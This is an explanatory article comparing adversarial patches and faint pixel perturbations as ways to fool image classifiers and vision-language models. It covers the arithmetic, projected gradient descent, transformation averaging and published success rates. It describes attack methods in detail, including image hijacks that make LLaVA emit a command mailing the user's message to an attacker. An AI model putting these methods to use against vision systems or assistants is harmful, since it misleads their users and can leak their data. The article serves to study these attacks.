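# Adversarial patches and faint perturbations: two ways to fool vision models, and how easily people notice each

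## How small changes to an image can fool a vision model

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered to make a computer vision model give a wrong answer, or an answer the attacker chose. Vision models sort photographs, check faces against identity documents, help cars read road signs and, in recent chatbots, answer questions about pictures. All of them make mistakes on blurred or unusual photographs. Adversarial examples differ from such photographs because someone has searched for a change that causes a mistake, and because people can usually still see the same objects in the altered image.

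One way to make an adversarial example is to cover part of the scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed a sticker and laid it on a table near a banana. An image classifier that had labelled the scene "banana" then labelled it "toaster". A sticker like this, or the same pattern pasted into the image file, is a *replacement patch*, a block of crafted pixels that overwrites part of an image and can change each pixel by any amount. A few weeks later, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, fooled a classifier with patches pasted into image files. The patches covered about 2% of the pixels and were well away from the main object.

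The other way is to shift the colours of the whole photograph by tiny amounts, without covering any object. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes a person could hardly see were enough to make image classifiers fail, and they coined the term "adversarial examples". The best-known example came a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. It still looked like the same photograph, but the classifier GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. The noise is an *additive perturbation*, a crafted pattern added to the original pixels, with a limit on how much each pixel may change.

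Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the idea behind both lines of work to theoretical research in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. They also credit Biggio and colleagues with discovering in 2013, independently of Szegedy's group, the same basic technique of using the model's own mathematics to find a change that will fool it.

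### Pixels, scores and gradients

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three whole numbers, one each for red, green and blue, ranging from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the most the format allows). The images that Karmon and colleagues used measured 299 by 299 pixels, so each contained 268,203 numbers. Researchers use the symbol ε (epsilon) for the largest change allowed to any colour value. They often divide every number by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, which is why one author may write ε as 8/255 and another as 0.03.

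A classifier is a function that takes those numbers and returns a score for every label on a fixed list, such as banana, toaster and panda. The label with the highest score is the answer. A last step usually converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, which are called the model's "confidence" in papers. Altering an image can change these percentages too, so it can receive the wrong label at 99% confidence.

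Suppose someone raises the red value of a single pixel by one step. The panda score will rise or fall slightly. The gradient lists how strongly, and in which direction, the score responds to an increase in each number in the image. Neural networks learn from a similar list of how each internal weight affects the network's error, and the same procedure, backpropagation, quickly computes the list for the pixels. An attacker who wants a higher gibbon score can therefore use the gradient to find which way to change all 268,203 values at once.

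Why should changes of one or two steps in 255 matter, though? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with the simplest possible classifier, one whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If an attacker moves each of *n* values by ε, always in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have an average size of *m*, then the score rises by

ε × *m* × *n*.

The limit ε stays the same however large the image is, while the total grows with *n*. For a 299 by 299 photograph and a change of a single step (ε = 1/255), the total is about 1,050 × *m*, as much as the attacker would gain by changing about 1,050 average values from zero to full brightness. Goodfellow and colleagues used a change of about this size in the panda picture, matching the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

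Random noise does not have this effect, because its pushes up and down mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues measured the difference on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For one small network, a crafted distortion averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of strength 0.1, nearly twice as much, caused no errors. Another network still got about half the digits right when random noise was so strong that people could hardly read them.

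Real networks are not weighted sums, and researchers disagree about why small changes fool them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build networks to behave almost linearly, because this makes them easy to train, so the reasoning about sums still applies. Their evidence was that a crude method, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount, fooled many kinds of network. This is decent evidence, since a single gradient would be a poor guide to a strongly curved function. Others have pointed to the training data, arguing that images contain patterns that help to predict the label but that human vision does not use, and that an attacker manipulates those patterns. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, set out several such accounts and called the matter open, and Vassilev and colleagues still wrote of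 "possible explanations" in 2025. For comparing patches with faint perturbations, which account is right matters less than the fact that many small contributions add up.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular answer, such as "toaster". Untargeted attacks are easier, but Wiyatno and colleagues point out that their successes can be trivial. The standard collection of test photographs includes both Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and making a model confuse the two achieves far less than making it mistake a dog for an aeroplane.

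The success rate of an attack is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted, so it depends heavily on what the attacker wanted. Karmon and colleagues give a clear case from 2018. They made patches that were *universal*, meaning that one patch works on many images and not only on the one it was made for, and pasted them into photographs that had played no part in making them. With colour values kept inside the valid range, the classifier chose the target label with at least 90% confidence in 28.3% of attempts. It ranked the target first, at any confidence, in 74.1%. In 78.9% it dropped the original label. All three figures describe the same patches on the same photographs, and an author could fairly call any of them the success rate. (The higher figures in the same paper, up to 100%, come from a version in which the patch could take values that no image file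 can store.)

### What the attacker knows about the model

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, and an attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues also include knowledge of the training data in their definition. They defend studying such well-informed attackers as a test of the worst case. That seems right, but it means that a white-box success rate is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

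In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send images to the model and read its answers. One option is to estimate the direction in which to change the image by testing many slightly different versions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against a classifier. The other option is to make the adversarial example on a substitute model whose weights are available and hope that it also fools the target. It often does, which researchers call transferability. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that a fair share of the images made to fool one network also fooled another, even one trained on different examples.

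Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, but Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Researchers looked through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using gradients.

### From classifiers to vision-language models

Much current work has moved on from the classifiers of 2013 to 2018 to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A substantial share of the attacks covered in the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) target these models. Such a model has a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into long lists of numbers called embeddings. A connecting layer translates these into the format that a language model uses for words, and the language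 model writes its answer from the translated image and the user's question. The model doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels, so an attacker has no single "panda" score to lower.

The pixels are still numbers, however, and the encoder still has a gradient. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked the encoder alone, which makes up between 1.6% and 18% of the four open models they tested. For a targeted attack they changed the pixels of one picture so that its embedding moved towards that of another picture. In their showpiece a photograph of a military tank, which they call visually indistinguishable from the original, led the model to describe an ambulance. For the untargeted version they moved the embedding away from where it had started, in any direction. With ε at 0.05, or about 13/255, and 1,000 test photographs, the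 results were these:

| Model | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.79% | 41.15% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

The columns differ because causing any wrong answer is easier than causing a chosen one. Zini and colleagues widened the gap by pairing source and target pictures at random, so an attack might have to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. They had no labels to compare, so they used another language model to judge whether two descriptions meant the same thing. The untargeted figures would be higher if that model strictly counted changes in wording as changes in content. They interpret the 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision as robustness, but it could equally mean that this attack is poorly suited to that encoder, since many earlier defences held only until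 someone tried a stronger attack.

These were white-box attacks, but that limits attackers less than it might seem because many developers publish their models' weights. Zini and colleagues note that an attacker can develop an attack on a public encoder and then use it against any system built on that encoder. Attacks on closed systems rely on transfer from other models. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares five methods on four models released in 2025, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weakest method succeeded in 4% of attempts on average and the strongest in 68%. An attempt counted as a success if the model's caption scored above 0.3 for how closely it matched the target. This is a lenient threshold, and the paper also reports results for stricter thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8.

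A model that can reason about an image, or enlarge a part of it, can still be fooled. In one example from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), OpenAI's o3 marked the central area of an altered image as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but its final answer was still close in meaning to the attacker's target. A single example cannot show how often that happens.

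### Which change would a person notice?

Both methods work on old classifiers, and additive perturbations, at least, also work on recent vision-language models. The two methods differ in how easily people can notice them. A sticker on a table is in plain view, while faint noise is spread over the whole picture. Researchers routinely call this noise imperceptible, but that claim needs testing on people. In *Pushing the Frontier*, participants judged about 30% of the images from one attack to be altered, at a limit of 16/255. Interpreting that figure also requires knowing how often the same people suspect an untouched photograph.

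Published papers disagree about whether confining a change to a small region makes it easier or harder to notice. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write that local changes "sacrifice stealth", because a change confined to a small region has to be strong to work. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) describes attacks on specific regions as "often less perceptible". The disagreement is partly about terms, since Sharma and colleagues mean overwritten blocks and the later paper means faint noise added to one region only. It also involves an open question about human vision, which is whether a strong change in a small area is easier to notice than a weak change across the whole image.

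Noticing a change to an image can mean seeing it or finding it suspicious. Wiyatno and colleagues distinguish *imperceptible* changes, which a person cannot see, from *inconspicuous* ones, which a person may see without finding them suspicious. A sticker on a lamp post, for example, is easy to see, but hardly anyone gives it a second look. To explain which method a person would notice, we need to ask first whether they can see the change, and then separately whether they would find it suspicious.

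## Replacing a block of pixels and adding a faint perturbation

Whether a person can see a change to an image depends partly on how much of the image it covers and how far it shifts the colours. A replacement patch is limited in how much it covers, while an additive perturbation is limited in how far it shifts the colours. These limits are the only real difference between the two methods, because both use the same arithmetic.

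### The two formulas

Let *x* be the original image, as an array of colour values, and *x′* the altered one. A replacement patch produces

*x′* = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *p*.

The mask *m* is an array of ones and zeros that marks which pixels the attacker may change, *p* is the patch, padded to the size of the image, and ⊙ means "multiply entry by entry". At each pixel one of the two terms is zero, so the pixel keeps its original value where the mask is 0 and takes the patch's value where the mask is 1. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2021) uses this formula and describes the attack as "completely replacing a part of original image". *VLA-Hijack* (2026) uses the same kind of mask to attack models that control robots from camera images and written instructions.

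An additive perturbation produces

*x′* = clip(*x* + *δ*), with every entry of *δ* between −ε and +ε.

The array *δ* (delta) holds one positive or negative number for each colour value in the image. The clip function changes any sum below 0 to 0 and any sum above 255 to 255, to keep the image valid. The condition on *δ* is ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖*δ*‖∞ is the ℓ∞ norm ("L-infinity norm"), the largest entry of *δ* ignoring signs. Researchers therefore call this an "ℓ∞ limit". *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives 10/255 as a popular choice for ε. The attacks on vision-language models described above used about 13/255 and 16/255.

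An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change any number of pixels. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compares it to a maximum budget that applies to each pixel separately. To limit the number of changed pixels, researchers use the ℓ0 norm, which counts them but, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out, does not measure how large the changes are. A replacement patch obeys an ℓ0 limit, and its changed pixels must also lie together in one block.

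### One pixel under each method

If a replacement patch covers a pixel whose red value is 180, that value can become anything from 0 to 255. An additive perturbation with ε = 8/255 can only change it to a value between 172 and 188, which allows 17 of the 256 possible values. A pixel near either end of the range has less room. A red value of 250 can fall to 242 but rise only to 255, because the clip function caps it there.

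The difference in area is just as large. In their first experiments, Karmon and colleagues used a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, which contains 5,292 colour values. They could set these values freely but could not change the other 262,911 in the photograph. An additive perturbation could have changed all 268,203 values, each by a few steps.

### Replacement is a large addition

We can write any replacement as an addition. Inside the mask, let *δ* = *p* − *x*, and outside it let *δ* = 0. Adding *δ* to the original then gives *x* + (*p* − *x*) = *p* inside the mask and leaves everything else as it was. If the patch has the value 30 where the photograph had 180, then *δ* is −150 at that point. Some authors do contrast the two operations. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), for example, distinguishes the replacement in Karmon's method from the "noise addition" of traditional attacks. The contrast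 is useful as a description of what an attacker does, but a single formula covers both methods:

*x′* = clip(*x* + *m* ⊙ *δ*), with every entry of *δ* between −ε and +ε.

If the mask contains only ones and ε is small, this is an additive perturbation. If the mask covers a small block and ε is 255/255, any value in the block can become any other value, and the result is a replacement patch. The attacker can choose the mask and ε independently, so there are four combinations:

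| Area | Each value changes by at most ε | Each value may change by any amount |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Additive perturbation | Unrestricted adversarial example |
| One region | Bounded patch | Replacement patch |

A bounded patch is a perturbation limited both to one region and to a small change per pixel. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* uses this method, adding noise only inside the region, where the mask is 1. With a limit of 8, a red value of 180 can move between 172 and 188 inside the region but stays at 180 outside it. An attacker who accepts both limits has fewer possible changes than one who accepts either alone, and a smaller area generally needs larger changes to fool the model.

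If an attacker can change any number of pixels by any amount, the problem is trivial unless some other restriction applies. The attacker could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon, and the label "gibbon" would be correct. Bai and colleagues use the name *unrestricted adversarial examples* for images that generative networks produce without a limit on patch size or pixel change. These images must instead look natural, and people must be able to recognize what they show.

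### Patches that fall between the categories

A semi-transparent patch lets part of the photograph show through. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) made such patches with the same replacement formula but let the mask take any value from 0 to 1. A mask value of 0.1 means 10% opacity, so the new colour is one tenth patch and nine tenths photograph. The change is 0.1 × (*p* − *x*), which is at most 25.5 in either direction, when a white patch covers black or a black patch covers white. Our red value of 180 could drop by at most 18, to 162, or rise by at most 7.5.

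A patch with 10% opacity throughout is a kind of bounded patch, whose limit depends on the colour underneath. The limit is fairly loose, since a pixel value can change by up to 25.5 out of 255, more than three times the change that ε = 8/255 allows.

Fendley and colleagues optimised the opacity of each point in the patch separately, along with its colour, instead of fixing it. They measured the average opacity, which they call "patch obtrusiveness". An average of 0.1 might mean that every point has 10% opacity, so no value changes by more than 25.5, or that a tenth of the points are fully opaque and the rest are clear, so some values could change by 255. The average is useful for comparing a large faint patch with a small solid one, as Fendley and colleagues did, but the limit on how much any value can change depends on the highest opacity in the patch.

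Disguised patches can cause a similar confusion. Brown and colleagues describe a camouflaged patch that stays within ε of a chosen starting picture. The ε limits how far the patch can differ from that picture, but the patch can still differ from the scene behind it by any amount. We therefore call it a replacement patch, even though its definition contains an ε.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, start from the photograph's own pixels and set no fixed ε. Instead, they add a penalty to the optimisation that is high for changes in smooth areas and low for changes in busy ones. Unlike a fixed limit, the penalty discourages large changes without forbidding them. Their patch is formally a replacement patch too, although they designed it to be invisible. The table sorts attacks by what the attacker is allowed to do, so two attacks in the same cell can look quite different to a person.

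### Projected gradient descent

To find a good *δ*, an attacker usually starts with a *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker tries to raise the loss for the correct label in an untargeted attack, or lower the loss for the chosen label in a targeted one. In both cases, the gradient gives the direction in which to change each colour value.

The crude method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size ε in that direction, although the gradient usually changes on the way. *Projected gradient descent* takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the untargeted version as

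*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α × sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ))).

Here, *t* is the step number, *L* is the loss and ∇*L* is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction for each value (up or down), so every value moves by the same amount α. The symbol Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, write the projection as two clips. The first limits the total change from the original image to between −ε and +ε, and the second limits the resulting colour to the valid range.

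Suppose that the red value of 180 can change by at most 8, that each step is 3 (for easy arithmetic), and that the gradient points upwards at first. After two steps the value is 186. The third step takes it to 189, and the projection brings it back to 188. If the gradient now points down, the next step takes it to 185. A value can reverse direction like this because all the other values in the image change at the same time, and each new gradient depends on those changes.

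A procedure like this could get stuck at a mediocre solution. Mądry and colleagues tested this on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. For each of five images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points inside the limit. The searches ended at many different points but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that this kind of search might miss a few much better solutions, and their evidence comes from the networks of 2017. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls the method the standard benchmark for evaluating defences.

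A benchmark that uses faint perturbations tests a model only within the chosen limit. If a model withstands every perturbation at 8/255, we still don't know how it would respond to a block of arbitrary pixels. Brown and colleagues warned in 2017 that defences against small perturbations might not hold against large ones, and gave this as a reason for studying patches.

The attacker uses nearly the same search for every cell of the table. For a bounded patch, the attacker computes the gradient only for the pixels inside the mask. For a replacement patch, the attacker also removes the bound ε but still clips pixel values to valid colours, as Karmon and colleagues did in the version of their attack that produced storable images.

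### Averaging over positions, sizes and rotations

A patch optimised for one photograph is fragile. When Karmon and colleagues moved such patches by a single pixel, the classifier went back to the original label with high confidence. The patches also failed in a different photograph unless the researchers copied a border of the original photograph along with them, about 25% wide on each side. This happened even though the patches in that experiment could take values beyond what an image file can store, which should have made them stronger.

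Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed a general remedy called *expectation over transformation*. An attacker who wants the image to work under many conditions includes those conditions in the optimisation. Brown and colleagues adapted the idea to patches by looking for the *p* that maximises

the average of log P(target | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*)).

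In this formula, *A* is the operation of pasting the patch *p* into a photograph *x* at location *l*, after a transformation *t* such as a rotation or a change of size. P is the probability that the model gives to the target label. The average is over random photographs, locations and transformations. The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so a patch that fails completely on some photographs gets a poor average even if it does very well on the others.

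Attackers can't compute this average over every possible case, so they estimate it by sampling. They paste the patch into a random photograph at a random place, size and angle, compute the gradient, adjust the patch slightly and repeat with another photograph. Over many rounds, adjustments that help in only one setting tend to cancel out, while those that help in most settings add up.

Karmon and colleagues did this with 100 photographs and random locations, but did not vary rotation or size. They then tested the new patches on photographs not used in training. On average, the classifier chose the target label with at least 90% confidence at 83% of the possible locations. These patches, too, could contain values that no image file can store, so the result shows that averaging removes the dependence on position, but not how well a real patch would work.

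Athalye and colleagues also used averaging without patches, altering whole images and the entire surface of objects, with a penalty for visible colour differences. They tested 1,000 altered images under random rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. Inception v3, a classifier of the time, gave the target label in 96.4% of cases on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surfaces and took 100 photographs of each from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%.

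Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work under a wider range of transformations. An attacker with a strict limit ε may not be able to make it large enough. The maker of a replacement patch has no such limit, but still has to find one block of pixels that works in every condition.

In 2020, Fendley and colleagues measured the effect of this compromise on patches against the classifier ResNet50. Training patches over a wide range of angles raised their average success rate across all angles but lowered their best success rate at any one angle. The researchers suggest that parts of the patch compete with each other at specific angles, and that training over a wider range reduces this competition. The parts then work over more angles but may do less well at any one of them.

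Fendley and colleagues found that patches trained at large sizes still worked fairly well when shrunk, while patches trained at small sizes did worse when enlarged. Placing a patch over the part of the photograph that the model relied on most gave only a slight advantage, which they did not consider statistically significant. The choice of target label made a far bigger difference, so a single success rate for patches can hide a lot of variation. With random locations in training and testing, the mean success rate was about 95% for the 15 easiest targets and 35% for the 15 hardest.

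Researchers now apply the same principle to vision-language models. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a single patch for attacking models that interpret infrared images. Training varies the camera conditions and bends the patch slightly, as an uneven surface would. The finished patch is used to attack classification, captioning and question answering without being optimised again for each image.

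### Why a patch is easier to reuse

The same point in three photographs might have pixel values of 20, 120 and 240. A patch with the value 200 at that point changes all three to 200, so the size of the change depends on the photograph (+180, +80 and −40). An additive perturbation of +8 changes them to 28, 128 and 248, so every photograph changes by the same amount but the results still differ.

A patch replaces the pixels it covers, so the network receives the same block of pixels whatever was underneath. If that block contains a pattern that strongly raises the score for "toaster", the pattern arrives intact every time. A faint perturbation is added to the pixels already there, so it may raise the toaster score on one photograph, while the original detail in another may cancel it.

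This advantage is limited, because the rest of the photograph still contributes to the scores. Karmon's patches made for a single photograph also erased the pixels underneath, but they failed on other photographs. Erasing those pixels makes a reusable patch easier to find, but the attacker still has to train it on many photographs.

The same kind of training can make an additive perturbation reusable. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one *δ* that would change the labels of most photographs. They went through 10,000 photographs in turn. Whenever *δ* failed on one, they added the smallest change that would make it succeed, then projected the total back into the limit. With a limit of 10/255, the perturbations changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on which of six classifiers they attacked.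 Even a *δ* computed from 500 photographs fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new ones. We can't compare these figures with Karmon's to see which method is easier to reuse, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any change of label, while Karmon's patches had to produce a particular one.

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) studied how a faint pattern can keep its effect when mixed with so many different photographs. They gave a classifier a photograph alone, a perturbation alone and the sum of the two. Each time they recorded the scores for all the labels, then checked which of the two separate inputs had scores more like those of the sum. They first tried this measure on pairs of ordinary photographs. Where the classifier gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, that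 photograph had the more similar scores in 96% of cases.

When a perturbation was made for one photograph, the classifier's scores for the two added together still resembled its scores for the photograph. The classifier treated the perturbation alone like noise, and the perturbation worked only when added to that photograph. With a universal perturbation targeting "sea lion", the scores for the sum instead closely followed those for the perturbation and were almost unrelated to those for the photograph. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a targeted universal perturbation contains features of its own and that the photographs act like noise added to it. The effect was weaker for untargeted universal perturbations.

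A universal perturbation behaves somewhat like a patch that covers the whole image, since the classifier responds mainly to the added pattern while a person sees mainly the photograph. But the perturbation has to work within ε on top of every possible background, whereas a patch replaces the background in the area it covers. This difference is a good reason to expect patches to be easier to reuse, but testing that expectation would require patches and perturbations made with the same target, training photographs and classifier.

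Universal additive perturbations also work on newer models. *LAMP* (2026) presents one for multimodal models that compare several images at once. Against one published defence, it succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 56% for an earlier method. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a perturbation that attackers develop on a substitute model, then use on other models along with a fixed word substitution in the text.

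Local changes can also work less well when the same ones are reused across pictures. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) describes an attack that normally finds the most sensitive places in each picture and alters small patches there. When all pictures had to share the same patches, the attack needed more queries and succeeded less often with the same budget. The paper's explanation is that the sensitive places differ from picture to picture, so no single set of locations suits them all.

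## Why changing fewer pixels takes larger changes

An attacker who leaves most of an image untouched must change the remaining pixels more. Simple arithmetic gives an estimate of how much more, and several experiments show where that estimate is accurate and where it fails.

### The linear estimate

If you multiply each colour value's gradient by its change and add up the results, you get about how much a small change to the image moves the model's score. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε moves the score most by changing all *d* values by ε in the helpful direction. The score then moves by about ε × *m* × *d*, where *m* is the average size of the gradients. This is Goodfellow's sum from the first section, with gradients in place of fixed weights.

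Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, use the same approximation for a single pixel. They also examined 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and found that 70.43% of the changes were exactly +ε or −ε, the largest changes allowed. On a perfectly linear model, nearly all of them would be. This is only weak evidence that models are approximately linear, because attacks that move every value by equal steps tend to reach the limit anyway.

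Now suppose that the attacker may change only *k* of the *d* values. If those values matter as much on average as the rest, a limit of ε′ gives a total of ε′ × *m* × *k*. To match the effect of changing the whole image by ε, the attacker needs

ε′ = ε × *d*/*k*.

Every pixel has three colour values, so we can count pixels instead of values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and a block of 60 by 60 has 3,600, or about one fourteenth as many. If a change of 4/255 across the whole image is enough, each pixel in the block must change about 14 times as much, or about 56/255. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

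| Region (pixels) | Share of the image | Levels needed to match 4 levels everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 100% | 4 |
| 160 × 160 | 51% | 8 |
| 100 × 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 80 × 80 | 13% | 31 |
| 60 × 60 | 7% | 56 |
| 40 × 40 | 3% | 125 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.5% | 784 |

Halving the side of the block quadruples the change needed in each value. The change in the last row is impossible because no value can change by more than 255 levels, and most can't change even that much. A value of 180, for example, can rise by 75 or fall by 180. These two distances always add up to 255, so if the gradient points up as often as down, the average possible change is 127.5 levels. A block of 40 by 40 is therefore about the smallest that could match a change of 4/255 everywhere, even if the attacker replaces its pixels freely.

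### Both limits on one model

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of limit on the same model and task. They used a white-box attack on LLaVA, an open vision-language model, looking for an image that would make it reply with one fixed sentence whatever the user asked. They trained each image on a large public set of instructions, then tested it on 1,000 instructions not used in training. An attempt succeeded only if the reply matched the sentence exactly.

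They also tried a harder task, which they call "leak context", where the model had to reply with a command that would email the user's message to the attacker. The reply had to match a fixed template character for character, with the user's words copied into it.

For each task, the experiments used additive perturbations at several values of ε, a square replacement patch in a fixed place, and one in a random place each time.

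| Limit | Share of pixels | Fixed sentence | Leak context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 32/255 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| ε = 16/255 | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| ε = 8/255 | 100% | 99% | 73% |
| ε = 4/255 | 100% | 94% | 80% |
| ε = 2/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε = 1/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed patch, 100 × 100 | 20% | 100% | 92% |
| Fixed patch, 80 × 80 | 13% | 100% | 79% |
| Fixed patch, 60 × 60 | 7% | 95% | 4% |
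| Fixed patch, 40 × 40 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 200 × 200 | 80% | 99% | 36% |
| Moving patch, 160 × 160 | 51% | 98% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 120 × 120 | 29% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed sentence needs a change of between 2 and 4 levels across the whole image. By the linear estimate, a 60 by 60 block would need between 28 and 56 levels, and a 40 by 40 block between 63 and 125. Both ranges are below the average room of 127.5 levels, so both patches should have worked, though the smaller one perhaps only just. The larger patch worked in 95% of attempts, but the smaller one never did.

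We can also reverse the calculation to estimate the smallest patch that should work. The estimated side is between 28 and 40 pixels, while in the experiment it was between 40 and 60. The calculation therefore underestimates the area needed, by a factor of at most about 4.6. That is fairly good for a calculation that uses only the model's response to faint changes.

The jump from 0% to 94% between 2/255 and 4/255 looks abrupt partly because a reply with one wrong character was scored as a failure, just like a reply that the image had not affected.

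The leak-context results fit the estimate less well. The estimate depends only on the number of pixels, so a patch that matches the 4/255 perturbation on one task should match it on every task. On the fixed-sentence task, a 60 by 60 pixel patch matched it (95% success against 94%). On the leak-context task, a patch of that size succeeded in only 4% of attempts, and the patch that matched was 80 by 80 pixels (79% against 80%), or 1.8 times the area.

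Small differences within the table don't mean much, though. The leak context attack succeeded in 80% of attempts at 4/255 but only 73% at 8/255, even though any image that satisfies the tighter limit also satisfies the looser one. The search at 8/255 must have found a less effective image.

The estimate fails badly for the moving patch. It gives about 8 levels for a 160 by 160 block, but this was the smallest moving patch that worked in tests by Bailey and colleagues, even though it could use any colours. A 120 by 120 moving patch failed completely despite covering four times the area of the successful fixed patch, so the number of pixels can't explain the difference. A fixed patch can exploit how the model processes one part of the picture, while a moving patch has to work everywhere. Bailey and colleagues noticed recognisable text and objects in the moving patches, which suggests that the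 search had found content that the model processes in much the same way wherever it appears.

The ε used in the estimate also depends on the task. In another experiment on LLaVA, Bailey and colleagues tried to make the model answer questions as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Whole-image changes of 4/255 had no effect on this task. The success rate was 10% at 16/255, 40% at 32/255, 70% at 64/255 and 85% with no limit. These figures come from only 20 test questions, but the contrast with the fixed sentence is large. The linear estimate can only convert a whole-image requirement into one for a smaller region, so the whole-image figure has to come from an experiment.

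### Equal totals, unequal effects

Bailey's patches could use any colours, so the results don't show how large a change each patch needed. A more direct test would vary the area and the limit together while keeping their product constant. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report the numbers for such a test in *Patch-Fool*, although they collected them to compare two kinds of image classifier.

A convolutional network builds up its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while a vision transformer cuts the image into tiles and lets each tile draw information from all the others, a mechanism called attention. Fu and colleagues used images of 196 tiles, each 16 by 16 pixels. They altered between one and four tiles, with various limits on how much each pixel could change, and measured how many of 2,500 photographs the classifier still labelled correctly. These altered tiles are bounded patches,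 in the terms used here.

The table below shows their results for ResNet-50, a convolutional network that correctly classifies about 76% of unaltered photographs. The product of area and limit is constant along each row. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Four tiles | Two tiles | One tile |
|---|---|---|
| 15.0% (at 8/255) | 23.2% (at 16/255) | 35.2% (at 32/255) |
| 5.9% (at 16/255) | 14.9% (at 32/255) | 29.2% (at 64/255) |
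| 2.4% (at 32/255) | 10.4% (at 64/255) | 24.6% (at 128/255) |

Within each row, accuracy rises each time the attacker concentrates the same total into fewer tiles. It would stay the same if the linear estimate were exact. Accuracy also rises for DeiT-S, one of the vision transformers, from 28% with four tiles at 8/255 to 46% with one tile at 32/255.

Some of the loss comes from pixel values reaching 0 or 255 before they have moved the full distance, but this effect is too small to explain the first row. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, it reduces a limit of 32 levels by only about 6%. The choice of tiles can't explain the first row either, because Fu and colleagues picked the most influential tiles first, which should have favoured the attack on a single tile.

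The most likely explanation is that the score stops changing in proportion to the change in the pixels. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, and after a large one, changing the same pixels further may have little effect. The results for a single tile on ResNet-50 fit this explanation. Doubling the limit from 64/255 to 128/255 lowered the accuracy only from 29.2% to 24.6%, and removing the limit lowered it to 24.0%. Adding a second tile without a limit lowered it to 6.7%, so at that point the attacker gains far more from changing a larger area than from making larger changes.

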